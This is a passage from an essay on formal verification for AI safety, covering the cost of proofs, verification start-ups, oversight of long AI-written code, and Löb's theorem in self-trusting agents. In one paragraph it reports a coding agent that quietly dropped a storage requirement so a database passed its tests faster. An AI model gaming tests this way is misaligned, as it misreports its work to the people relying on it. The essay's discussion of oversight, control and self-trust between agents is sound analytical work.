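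The example for 2026 is the xv6 kernel. If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on all 102 days of the project, and a person-year has 220 working days, their labour comes to 0.93 person-years. If writing xv6 without a proof would take as much labour per line as seL4, its 6,657 lines would take 3.8 person-years.

The computing cost is a rough estimate. The two researchers paid under $3,000 for subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud machines, but a subscription can be much cheaper than paying per token. Anthropic's agents produced about 460 tokens per line of the Fermat proof. At that rate, xv6's 1.6 million lines would take about 740 million tokens, which would cost about $15,000 at $20 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Allowing $50,000 for all computing, including the text the agents read, equals the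 cost of a quarter of a person-year at $200,000 a year.

| Cost in person-years | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 | xv6, if AI made the kernel ten times cheaper to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved kernel | 5 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| People's work on the proof | 20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Computing | Ignored | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Extra cost of the proof | 400% | 31% | 310% |

On these assumptions, the extra cost fell from four times the cost of the kernel to less than a third of it. The comparison is rough because the two theorems differ, xv6 is a teaching system, and few others know as much about verifying kernels as the two people who wrote its proof. Both figures include the cost of building new tools, so verifying a second kernel would cost less in either case. The seL4 team expected that repeating the work would take six person-years, an extra cost of 120 percent.

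The last column should worry advocates of proof, because a rival who skips the proof can use AI too. If AI makes the unproved kernel ten times cheaper (an illustrative figure), the same proof again costs three times as much as the kernel. To compete on cost alone, proof has to get cheaper faster than code does.

Whether proof can compete on cost depends largely on what it replaces. At $200,000 per person-year, the xv6 proof cost about $236,000, or $35 per line, while the rule of thumb for high-security certification is $1,000 per line. Proof should be much cheaper for anyone who would otherwise pay for certification, but most software would not otherwise be certified, so proof would be an added cost.

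The model doesn't apply to learned behaviour. The main difficulty with a trained network is that nobody knows a short proof about it, so there is no labour figure to put into the formula.

### Whether provable systems are weaker

The premise that provable systems are weaker is now much less convincing for the code around an AI. A sandbox or an access-control system doesn't need to learn anything, and the AI inside it can be any network. Replying to critics in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* in 2024, Omohundro argued that developers can design their systems for verification, so they don't have to verify arbitrary software. That would have meant rebuilding a lot of existing code. But xv6 wasn't designed for verification, and its provers changed little of its code apart from fixing bugs. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved their theorems about the unmodified code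 of Signal's library.

A verified sandbox can still make an AI less useful if its rules are too strict. The proof doesn't cause this loss, since an unverified sandbox with the same rules would have the same effect.

A proof can help AI agents improve the code they write. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly optimized lean-zip, the verified compression library. After each change, Lean rechecked that decompression returned the original data, and the agents could keep only changes that passed. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust, a language known for speed. Other libraries remained faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

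Tests alone give an agent more room to cheat than proofs do. Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The database still passed its tests. A theorem that whatever a user saves can be read back would have ruled out this shortcut. With such a check, engineers can let agents try optimizations that would otherwise be too risky. However, lean-zip is only one project, and compression has an unusually simple specification.

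The premise still holds for learned behaviour. Image classifiers trained for provable robustness label fewer photographs correctly than those trained conventionally, an alignment tax that researchers have measured. Tegmark and Omohundro propose translating what a network has learned into ordinary code, but this requires an explanation of the network accurate enough to reproduce its abilities, and nobody has one for large language models. A developer who insisted on provable behaviour today would have to give up the kind of system that customers want.

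### Whether anyone can write the theorem

This premise matters more now that a company can cheaply buy a proof of the wrong theorem. Tolmach and Klaus collect evidence about formal descriptions written by language models. When asked for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps several computers in agreement, Claude returned essentially the published specification of the algorithm that Etcd uses. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Descriptions written by leading models scored close to 100 percent for syntax and about 46 percent for agreement with the real program.

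AI reviewers don't reliably catch these failures either. In one study of specifications for Rust programs, they missed a quarter of them.

How much this matters depends on what the theorem is about. For the code around an AI, Tegmark and Omohundro think it's quite easy to state the requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Code that an AI writes for a bank could come with a theorem that money never disappears during a transfer. People have to choose these requirements and read them carefully, but they know what they want.

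The problem of proving that an AI's effects on the world will be safe has changed little since MIRI's work on it in 2013. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and recommend starting with easier ones. Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) adds that formal models of the physical world produce estimates, not the guarantees that advocates promise. An estimate that a DNA synthesizer will make a dangerous pathogen 1 percent of the time is worth much less than a guarantee that it never will, so a company would bear the extra cost of proof-based safety for a weaker assurance.

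### Kleppmann's forecast

In December 2025 Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream in software engineering. Kleppmann expected proofs to become vastly cheaper and to be fully automated in the next few years. AI-generated code also gives people a new reason to want proofs, because somebody has to make sure the code works, and Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove this than have people review it. Kleppmann thinks programmers could then stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine code that a compiler produces.

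A year later, the forecast looks accurate about the technology. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) concludes that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, and in the Signal project agents searched for proofs without human help. Mainstream use has come more slowly, and the large proofs of 2026 came mostly from AI companies and verification specialists. Lorica thinks most engineering teams aren't ready to verify entire applications and should begin by using formal methods to find bugs. For example, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, got 16 proposed fixes from a few prompts asking Claude to formalize one of the company's software packages. That is useful, but as Tolmach and Klaus point out, it doesn't establish that the package is correct.

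Kleppmann suspected that the last obstacle would be cultural, because engineers would have to realize that proof had become practical. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* describes a more technical obstacle, in that verification tools are fragmented and hard to deploy at scale.

### Replacing human review

The argument about review could reverse the last column of the cost table. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes the strongest version of it. It argues that people have treated verification as an added burden for sixty years, but when AI writes code faster than anyone can read it, the code is usable only with a proof checker.

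In the model, this means subtracting the review that the proof makes unnecessary. The xv6 proof took 1.18 person-years, or about 260 working days. It saves time overall if people would otherwise spend longer than that reading and debugging the kernel. Reading the 6,657 lines once in that time would mean covering 26 lines a day, which is slower than most teams would go. But people have to review every change to the code, whereas agents can repair the proof. For software that changes every day and must not fail, the proof could well save more time than it takes.

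The same paper concedes that AI has not, by itself, reduced the work needed to trust a proof, because people still have to review the specification. Kleppmann agrees, but expects specifications to be far quicker to write than proofs used to be. That is plausible for lean-zip but less so for Signal, whose theorems depend on far longer specifications.

Attacks also make unproved code more expensive. Galois reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can run the same search, and they need only one exploitable bug. Kleppmann originally explained the neglect of verification by saying that bugs cost less than proofs, and AI is changing both costs. Galois sells verification services, but the Firefox figure supports its argument. Users still bear much of the cost of bugs, though,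 so a developer may still find it cheaper to do without proof.

### Faster development and the problem of timing

If proof saves developers more effort than it takes, it also speeds up AI development. Developers already train models on whether Lean accepts their proofs, and agents that can check their own code can build training software faster. Companies that care little about safety would adopt proof too. This would be very good for the security of ordinary software, since nobody would need to coordinate or accept a competitive disadvantage. But it would give careful developers no advantage over careless ones, and it could shorten the time left for the harder problem of making learned behaviour safe, where easier proof helps much less.

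Adoption may take too long. Omohundro expected the transition to provably safe systems to be very challenging, perhaps with "great hardship and loss of life", because attackers could exploit older systems in the meantime. Proofs about existing code shorten the transition somewhat, but someone still has to choose the theorem, fix the bugs that turn up, and get the corrected version to users.

Tegmark and Omohundro would deal with competition by making proof compulsory. They compare their plan to drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy experts at an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new medicine. For AI, the proof-checking chips they propose would enforce the rule. In Christiano's terms, governments would force everyone to pay the tax. That would require the global coordination that competitive safety methods were supposed to make unnecessary.

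Bayesian Investor gave the plan about a 50 percent chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the world coordinated to require it, but found it hard to see how that coordination would happen. The blog guessed that progress would pause for one to ten years if insurers demanded safety proofs for advanced AI chips. It couldn't predict whether the pause would end because someone had found the proofs or because governments could no longer enforce the rules.

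## Companies building verified reasoning and their safety claims

Galois and other companies have a commercial interest in the argument that proof can compete. By late November 2026, six start-ups that build AI for formal proof had raised a total of about $650 million. They and their backers claim that proof can stop AI from making up answers, protect software against AI attackers, let people oversee AI work that is too long to read, and help control much more general AI.

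The two largest companies, Harmonic and Axiom Math, began with mathematics. Vlad Tenev, who runs the trading app Robinhood, and Tudor Achim founded Harmonic in 2023. Harmonic has announced three funding rounds totaling $295 million, and Nvidia later joined the most recent one, according to Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026). Carina Hong left Stanford in March 2025 to found Axiom, which has raised about $264 million (YesPress, *Carina Hong*). Math, Inc., whose founders include the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy, makes an agent called Gauss that translates published mathematics into Lean. The only funding figure for Math, Inc. comes from a database listing, VCBacked's *Math*.

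The others concentrate on software. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who worked together on the 2024 paper about compact proofs, founded Theorem. &Truth (pronounced "and truth") announced itself on October 29, 2026. According to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*, its founders are Clark Barrett of Stanford, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore and Chris Hsu, who used to run an investment firm. *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) describes Sequent, a London company founded by Charles Cooper, who leads work on a programming language for the Ethereum blockchain, and Ramana Kumar, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Kumar is presumably the person who published the false Collatz disproof.

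| Company | Latest funding | Product | Strongest published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $120 million, November 2025 | Aristotle, which proves theorems and checks C code and chip designs | Formal proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad |
| Axiom Math | $200 million, March 2026 | A prover for mathematics, now also aimed at AI-written code | A Lean formalization of the existing proof of the classification of finite simple groups |
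| Math, Inc. | $15 million, March 2026 | Gauss | A Lean formalization of the existing proofs about the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions |
| Theorem | $6 million | Tools that verify AI-written code | No-crash proofs for 123 libraries, with Anthropic |
| &Truth | $70 million, October 2026 | None yet | None yet |
| Sequent | $2.2 million, November 2026 | Alan, which proves safety rules about code | A limit on what users can take from one type of pool at Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange |

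Most of these companies depend on Lean, which the nonprofit Lean Focused Research Organization maintains. In a June presentation, the nonprofit counted more than 250,000 installations of Lean and over 9,000 code repositories that use it. Some of Lean's leading developers also work for companies. Leonardo de Moura, its chief architect, is a vice president at Amazon's cloud business, according to *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026). Ullrich, who helped design the current version of Lean, has joined &Truth while keeping a role at the nonprofit (Ullrich, 2026). These jobs could affect which features get built first. They threaten proof checking less, because anyone can export a Lean proof and run it through a kernel that someone else wrote.

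### Answers that AI can't make up

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state false things fluently. Harmonic's funding announcement describes an AI that "guarantees accuracy and eliminates hallucinations". Pramaana Labs, which raised $27 million in June 2026, sells a system that withholds any answer it can't prove, starting with tax, medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and financial compliance (SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026)).

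Verified reasoning works only if someone translates the question into formal language without changing its meaning and the facts used in the proof are true. Mathematics meets both conditions fairly well. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* reports the company's Olympiad result, and Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) covers papers from Axiom that come with formal proof certificates.

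Tax is harder. A self-employed person in the United States can deduct the cost of a room at home only if they use it regularly and exclusively for business. A prover can show that the deduction follows from the rules and the stated facts, but not that the person really uses the room only for business. It also needs a formal definition of "exclusively", which tax lawyers could dispute. The result would still be useful, because most mistakes in applying complicated rules are probably ordinary errors of logic or omission. Medical diagnosis fits the method much less well, since symptoms usually make a disease more or less likely without implying it.

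Harmonic's product for software uses a fixed program to turn the customer's C code into Lean. The customer can then describe a property in English, and AI writes it as a Lean theorem. Harmonic's *Aristotle* promises that "a result never rests on the AI being right". That is true of the proof, but the theorem is only what the customer meant if the AI translated the property correctly.

The page's own example is Heartbleed, a bug found in 2014 in software that encrypts web traffic. An attacker sent a few bytes and claimed to have sent up to 64,000, and the server replied with that many bytes from its memory, sometimes including passwords. The property Harmonic wants to prove is that the response is never longer than the request. A translator could read this in two ways:

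```
Intended:  bytes returned ≤ bytes the server actually received
Mistaken:  bytes returned ≤ bytes the request claims to contain
```

Lean would accept a proof of the mistaken version, because the vulnerable server satisfies it. A programmer could catch the error by reading the theorem, but not by reading only the English sentence and the word "proved".

Aristotle limits such misunderstandings considerably by listing the assumptions behind each proof, returning a counterexample when a property is false, and marking anything it couldn't settle as unresolved. Looking for counterexamples also helps find bad specifications. VERINA is a benchmark in which each short program comes with a formal statement of what it must do. Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, reports that Harmonic's system proved 160 of the statements and disproved 23. In those 23 cases,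 about 12 percent of the benchmark, the program and its specification didn't match.

Hong has described Axiom's aim more cautiously than the coverage has. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) describes a plan to eliminate the risk of hallucinations permanently, but Hong told YesPress that "it's not about erasing hallucination or catching mistakes" and that the aim is to build in rigor before errors happen.

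### Software that resists AI attackers

Theorem's study with Anthropic starts from the claim that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the standard defenses are no longer enough. Gross told VentureBeat that as hacking gets cheaper, "the only viable solution is asymmetric defense", meaning protection that doesn't need a matching increase in the defender's resources. Barrett explains in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that testing tools find plenty of problems, but nobody knows when they have found the last one. A proof establishes that no bugs of one particular kind remain.

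Proof-based security works if the theorem covers the attacks that matter and the attacker has no easier way in. In 2021 Cooper accidentally introduced a flaw into the compiler for Vyper, the Ethereum language, and in July 2023 attackers used it to take more than $60 million from Curve and other projects. A proof about the programs' source code could have missed the flaw, because the compiler added it during translation. Kumar, who had helped create a compiler with a correctness proof, offered to help prove Vyper's compiler correct, and Sequent grew out of that work.

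Curve is Sequent's first paying customer. For one type of Curve's pools, Alan has proved that no user can take more than a set limit from the depositors, whatever actions the user performs and in whatever order. Testing can't cover every order, since ten possible actions give 10²⁰ sequences of twenty actions. A proof can treat the limit as an invariant, like `i ≤ n` in the C loop, and then only has to show that each action preserves it. HOL4, an older proof assistant that contains no AI, checks the proof.

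I find this the most convincing use of the security argument so far, partly because the task suits proof well. The code holds money, attackers are certain to come, and a limit on withdrawals is easy to state. The theorem doesn't protect against stolen passwords, and it doesn't cover every pool. The library proofs by Theorem and Anthropic cover much more widely used software, but they mostly rule out crashes and memory errors.

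Harmonic also entered the software and chip design verification market in October 2026, according to KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. On its page, Harmonic describes a bug in a chip design that appeared only after 110,000 clock cycles, which ordinary testing could easily miss.

&Truth has made the largest promise, estimating that AI speeds up formal verification at least 100 times and that its own automation adds another factor of 100. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, notes that the announcement included no benchmarks. Taken literally, a 10,000-fold gain would reduce the 20 person-years of the seL4 proof to about three and a half hours. But the figure is supposed to cover only generating proofs, and the xv6 researchers spent their time on planning and specifications, which faster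 proof generation doesn't remove. &Truth also plans a "specification factory" to turn business requirements into formal ones, which seems to me the part of its plan most worth watching.

### Oversight of work too long to read

Gross says there is no obvious way to review 60,000 lines of code. Agrawal wants people to be able to oversee an AI as good as Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and not just one as good as an average engineer. *Asking the Right Question*, an April 2026 essay on a Stanford site that does not promote a product, makes the same argument. It predicts that informal expert review will fail as AI arguments become superhuman, and proposes that people check only whether the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

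So people have to read something much shorter than the work itself. The company Theorem describes a customer with a 1,500-page specification for a data parser and a buggy old program. Theorem reduced the document to an executable specification of a few hundred lines, and its system then wrote 16,000 lines of code, which the customer deployed without anyone reading them. The new parser runs a hundred times faster. This is the company's own account of an unnamed customer. It mentions a tool that checks the code against the specification, but doesn't make clear whether the tool proves that they agree or tests it. Someone also had to decide that a few hundred lines captured what mattered in the 1,500 pages.

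Gauss shows how well the method can work for mathematics. A member of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that Gauss was given only the paper with Maryna Viazovska's proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions. It produced about 120,000 lines of Lean. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) reports that Gauss also shortened the whole formalization, including the 8-dimensional case, from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. Readers who trust Lean's kernel to check the proof need to read only a small fraction of these lines.

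The project caused some friction with mathematicians who were working on the same formalization. The company member conceded that it might have looked to outsiders as if the company had kept its progress secret, and promised to be more careful.

Harmonic's Aristotle rebuilt an algorithm from the plasma control system of DIII-D, a fusion laboratory, in four hours, working from one research paper and a 254-word prompt. It verified the safety of the C code and produced a logically equivalent hardware version. Harmonic describes safety, for its C product, as the absence of undefined behavior, such as reading outside the code's memory. The proofs don't show whether the algorithm controls a plasma well.

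Keles thinks easier proof has made this confusion much worse. When CompCert or seL4 was called verified, readers could assume that the theorem was worth proving, because experts had staked years of work and their reputations on it and others had reviewed it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the world's software by ten and its "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than that kind of review can cover. Keles would abolish the phrase "formally verified" and make people name the property they proved. Keles credits Anthropic and Theorem for stating the limits of their library proofs.

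### Control of more general AI

Gross has also argued, much more broadly, that without "a radically different economics of oversight", people will end up deploying systems they don't control. TBPN Digest's *Axiom Math raises $200M to build mathematical superintelligence using formal verification* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Hong, presents Axiom's bet as a way for people and AI to build up to superintelligence together without solving interpretability. Szegedy has argued that autoformalization offers "a robust path toward AI safety", in the words of TWIML's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*.

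Proof could provide this kind of control if everything dangerous the AI does had to pass a checker first and people could formally specify what counts as dangerous. An AI that only produces Lean proofs comes close to meeting these conditions, as Tegmark and Omohundro argued, provided it can't fool the checker. An AI that answers email, gives advice or manages staff is far from meeting them, since most of what it does has no formal specification. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, written by a supporter of formal methods, rejects trying to capture human morality in a specification because a strong optimizer would exploit the gaps.

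None of the six companies has demonstrated control over a general AI system. Theorem's founders got useful guarantees only for very small networks in their research on compact proofs. The company proves properties of code that AI writes.

### Provers that train on their own successes

Critics can point out that the same technology makes AI more capable, because a prover can improve by training on its own checked proofs, as AlphaProof did. The companies acknowledge this. Theorem calls the feedback from its translation project a "dense reward signal". TWIML's *Building an AI Mathematician with Carina Hong* (2025) describes Hong's aim of building a self-improving system. One sentence in the summary of Szegedy's interview promises both safety and data for training models that surpass human scientists.

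None of the companies seems to have answered this criticism directly. Their best defense is probably that a proof checker is much harder to fool than a human grader, so training with one does less to reward answers that only sound convincing. And the large AI companies would train on proofs even without these start-ups. But a model that gets better at long chains of reasoning may also get better at other things, including finding ways around safeguards. The criticism applies most clearly to Harmonic, Axiom and Math, Inc., which make superintelligence part of their pitch, and much less to Sequent, which sells proofs about particular programs.

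### Safety as a way to raise money

Talk of safety can attract investors, and some investors come from the AI safety world. Sequent's investors include the firm of Jaan Tallinn, a longtime funder of AI safety work who led Anthropic's first large investment round. Theorem's investors include SAIF and Halcyon, both of which back AI safety projects. &Truth credits "a group of formative AI safety and venture capital leaders" without naming any. &Truth is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. That status allows it to put safety first but gives outsiders little power to make it do so.

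Still, safety claims can't explain most of the money these companies have raised. Harmonic and Axiom have raised about 86 percent of the total, mainly from general venture capital firms, and both sell mathematical ability at least as much as safety. Theorem and Sequent, which make the most specific safety arguments, have raised $8.2 million between them. Investors in Math, Inc. mostly make a commercial case, which Hack VC's *Why We Invested in Math Inc* sums up as "wherever software must not fail, a proof is the product".

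Groups without a product to sell also make the argument about oversight. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* warns that AI output is growing faster than people's ability to audit it, and that society could both suffer security failures and miss out on useful AI that nobody trusts enough to adopt. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* begins with the same problem, that AI work is easier to produce than to audit. The total budget of ARIA's programme is about an eighth of what the six companies have raised.

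Public funding isn't always for safety, though. DARPA, the US military's research agency, supports Math, Inc. through a programme meant to speed up mathematics. A presentation about it, hosted by the Topos Institute (2026), lists four challenges for autoformalization, all about reducing human effort. Two of them, whether the formal version means the same as the original and whether the proof proves the formal version, are also the main things a safety-minded buyer would want to know.

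ARIA's latest call, which includes a separate team of attackers, sets a stricter standard for its projects than any of the companies appears to set for itself. Sergey says that trust in software should depend on "independently checkable proof, not any company's word, including ours". Customers could apply that principle to &Truth's first product by asking for the theorem, its assumptions and the proof, and then for an attack by someone the company doesn't pay.

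## Löb's theorem and the limits of self-trust

These companies sell ways to check an AI's work from outside. MIRI's researchers wanted the agent itself to prove that it could trust a successor's reasoning before building the successor. Two theorems about formal systems limit what such an agent can prove.

### What the theorems state

Gödel assigned a code number to every statement and proof in a formal system. "The system proves X" then becomes a claim about numbers, so a system that covers arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. Let T be any consistent system that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program can list. □X means "T proves X", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

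```
Gödel's second theorem:  T does not prove ¬□⊥
Löb's theorem:           if T proves □X → X, then T proves X
```

The formula ¬□⊥ means that T doesn't prove a contradiction, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent T can't prove this formula. The formula □X → X, called a reflection principle, means that if T proves X, then X is true. Anyone who thinks T is sound accepts all of its reflection principles, but by Löb's theorem T proves the principle for X only when it also proves X. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* recounts that the logician Raymond Smullyan called reasoners with this limit modest, because they vouch only for particular beliefs that they have good reasons to hold.

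Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. In logic, "not A" means the same as "A implies a contradiction", so ¬□⊥, which states that T is consistent, is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, the reflection principle for ⊥. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this principle, T would also prove ⊥, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that state their own provability. Suppose T proves that H is equivalent to □H. Then T proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

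### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof uses three rules about provability.

- Necessitation: if T proves A, then T proves □A. T can confirm a finished proof by checking its lines.
- Distribution: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). A proof of A and a proof of A → B combine into a proof of B.
- Introspection: T proves □A → □□A. This is necessitation again, but as a theorem inside T.

The proof also uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then X". Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers guarantees that such a sentence exists for any X. If T proves □X → X, then T also proves each of these lines.

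```
 1.  L ↔ (□L → X)         how L is built
 2.  L → (□L → X)         from 1
 3.  □(L → (□L → X))      necessitation, 2
 4.  □L → □(□L → X)       distribution, 3
 5.  □L → (□□L → □X)      distribution, 4
 6.  □L → □□L             introspection
 7.  □L → □X              from 5 and 6
 8.  □X → X               the assumption
 9.  □L → X               from 7 and 8
10.  L                    from 1 and 9
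11.  □L                   necessitation, 10
12.  X                    from 9 and 11
```

Lines 1 to 7 show that, for any X, if L is provable, so is X. The proof uses the assumption only at line 8. Line 9 is what L states, so T has proved L. That makes L provable, and X follows.

The argument resembles an old puzzle about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then X", which seems to prove any X. L refers to proof instead of truth, so the argument needs the reflection principle for X to prove X in T. If T had a reflection principle for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

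### Two agents and a water tank

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents in 2013. MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013 refined the work, according to its announcement post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

Suppose agent A controls the valve of a water tank, and its goal G is that the tank never overflows. A acts only when it has a proof in the formal system T that the action achieves G. A is considering whether to build B, a faster agent that would take over the valve. B would follow the same rule and also use T.

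Here b stands for "B performs action b". To approve B, A has to prove b → G for every action b that B might take. The natural argument for this has three lines.

```
1.  b → □(b → G)            B acts only on proofs in T
2.  □(b → G) → (b → G)      reflection principle
3.  b → G                   from 1 and 2
```

A can establish line 1 by reading B's code. Line 2 is a reflection principle, so by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T also proves b → G. This isn't a problem if b is "keep the valve shut", because A can easily prove that b is safe. But B might work out a complicated filling schedule next month, and A can't use line 2 for that schedule unless it can already prove the schedule safe. If A could do that for everything B might think of, it would have little need for B.

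Adding line 2 to T as an axiom for every action would make T prove b → G for every b, including "leave the valve open forever". This is the Löbian obstacle. Hibbard points out that A needs to know at least that B's system is consistent, and since that system is T, Gödel's theorem rules this out too.

The same reasoning applies if B is A's future self. A cannot prove in T that its future proofs will be right.

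The obstacle concerns proofs that A hasn't seen. If B hands over a complete proof that the new schedule is safe, A can check each line and accept the conclusion without a reflection principle. This leaves room for schemes in which a proof assistant checks whatever a successor submits. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, by the mathematician Nik Weaver, points out that the proof might be astronomically long, even when there is a short proof that it exists. A would then have to check the full proof despite already knowing the result.

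### Successors with weaker systems

Löb's theorem allows a system to prove the reflection principles of a weaker one. In one sequence of such systems, T₀ is Peano arithmetic and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ with all of Tₙ's reflection principles added as axioms. An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve any successor that acts on proofs in T₀.

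So each agent has to build a successor that can prove less than the agent itself can, which is the opposite of self-improvement. The chain is also finite. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ gets a hundred generations, while the early argument for proof was about systems that might modify themselves thousands of times.

Herreshoff found an endless sequence of systems in which each one proves the reflection principles of the next. It has a different fault, the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is for some agent to press a button eventually. The first agent proves that its successor will make sure this happens, and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Each agent had a proof that it would be, so an agent can also trust its successors too much.

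### Parametric polymorphism

Another method lets every generation use the same system. It adds to T a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom for each formula φ.

```
if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)
```

The agents' rule also changes, so that they act only after proving that the tank won't overflow during the next κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Suppose B takes over one step from now. B will act only after proving that the following κ steps are safe, and the axiom lets A rely on κ − 1 of them. A checks the first step itself, which makes κ steps in all, as A's own rule requires. A can therefore build B, and B can build another agent in the same way.

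Induction on κ shows that the axiom does not let T prove anything false. The axiom is trivially true when κ is 0. If all of T's axioms are true when κ is n, then so are all of T's theorems, which makes the axiom true when κ is n + 1. T's theorems therefore hold for every value of κ, and a person who follows this argument can conclude that the tank is safe forever.

The agent can't draw the same conclusion in T. T's theorems also hold when κ is 0, so T can't prove that κ is greater than 0, and A can't prove that its guarantee covers any steps. One worry was that a later agent would discover that κ was too small and refuse to build a successor. A reply under *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* answers that an agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ and can always build another like itself.

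The method works less well for goals without a time limit, such as filling the tank at least once. If B proves that this will happen, A can conclude only that it will happen if κ is greater than 0. Each generation weakens the conclusion further, so the designer has to decide in advance how many generations to allow.

### Weaver's notion of assertibility

Weaver first considers a simple repair that lets A treat a proof of □X as a proof of X. This works when B reports that it has proved X, but it leaves gaps. For example, A might prove "either X is true or T proves X" without being able to prove either half.

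Self-trust is harder for general statements. Let P(n) be the claim that n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T can prove that, for every n, T proves P(n). If n isn't such a code number, a finite check proves P(n). If it is, T is inconsistent and proves everything. But T can't conclude that P(n) is true for every n, because that would be a proof of its own consistency.

Weaver's solution is a new predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. If X holds, then X is assertible, but the system has no general rule for inferring X from "X is assertible". It also gives up the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, the system proves both that each of its own theorems is assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. It can prove that the sentence "this sentence is not assertible"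 is false without reaching a contradiction.

Both gaps close if A may act whenever it proves that X is assertible. For example, "either X is true or T proves X" implies that X is assertible. Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

The drawback is that A proves only that B's actions are assertibly safe, which is weaker than proving that they are safe. The designer has to decide that the weaker claim is good enough to act on. This is reasonable, but the justification for that decision comes from outside the agent's system.

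### Limits on proof length and on the universe

Andrew Critch developed a version of Löb's theorem about proofs of at most k symbols, for agents with limited time and memory. For any fixed k, the theory T proves "if X has a proof of at most k symbols, then X", because there are only finitely many candidate proofs to check. Either one of them proves X, or none does and the assumption is false.

This way around the obstacle is impractical, because searching every proof of 100 symbols from a 50-letter alphabet means checking about 10¹⁷⁰ candidates. A would have to check in advance every proof that B might find. Critch's theorem rules out the obvious shortcut of using one general proof instead. If T has a single proof of the reflection principle for a family of statements X(k), for all large k, with a length limit that grows fast enough, then T also proves X(k) for all large k, as in Löb's original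 theorem.

Critch mainly wanted to use Löb's theorem rather than avoid it. The theorem makes two copies of DupocBot cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* notes that this models an agent embedded in the world of mathematics, whereas a person deals with the outside world.

Hibbard proposes avoiding infinity. He estimates that the universe can have at most 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ different states over the next trillion years. In a theory about finitely many things, a program could in principle settle any statement by checking every case. Such a theory is consistent, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it because it can't express its own consistency in Gödel's sense, which is a claim about infinitely many possible proofs.

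That removes the contradiction but not the practical problem. No agent can check that many cases, so it has to look for short proofs and may not find them, as Hibbard acknowledges. A would still need a short reason to believe proofs that B hasn't written yet. Hibbard also mentions Dan Willard's systems, which prove their own consistency. They are weaker than Peano arithmetic, so an agent that used one could prove less.

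### Probabilities instead of proofs

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch results for utility maximizers that address this gap under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. Logical inductors, the market-like reasoners described earlier, also trust their later estimates to some degree.

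Probabilistic trust is closer to how people trust one another, and it is probably the most realistic of these workarounds. But small doubts about each successor can again add up over the generations, which proof was meant to prevent.

### Logics that leave out a rule

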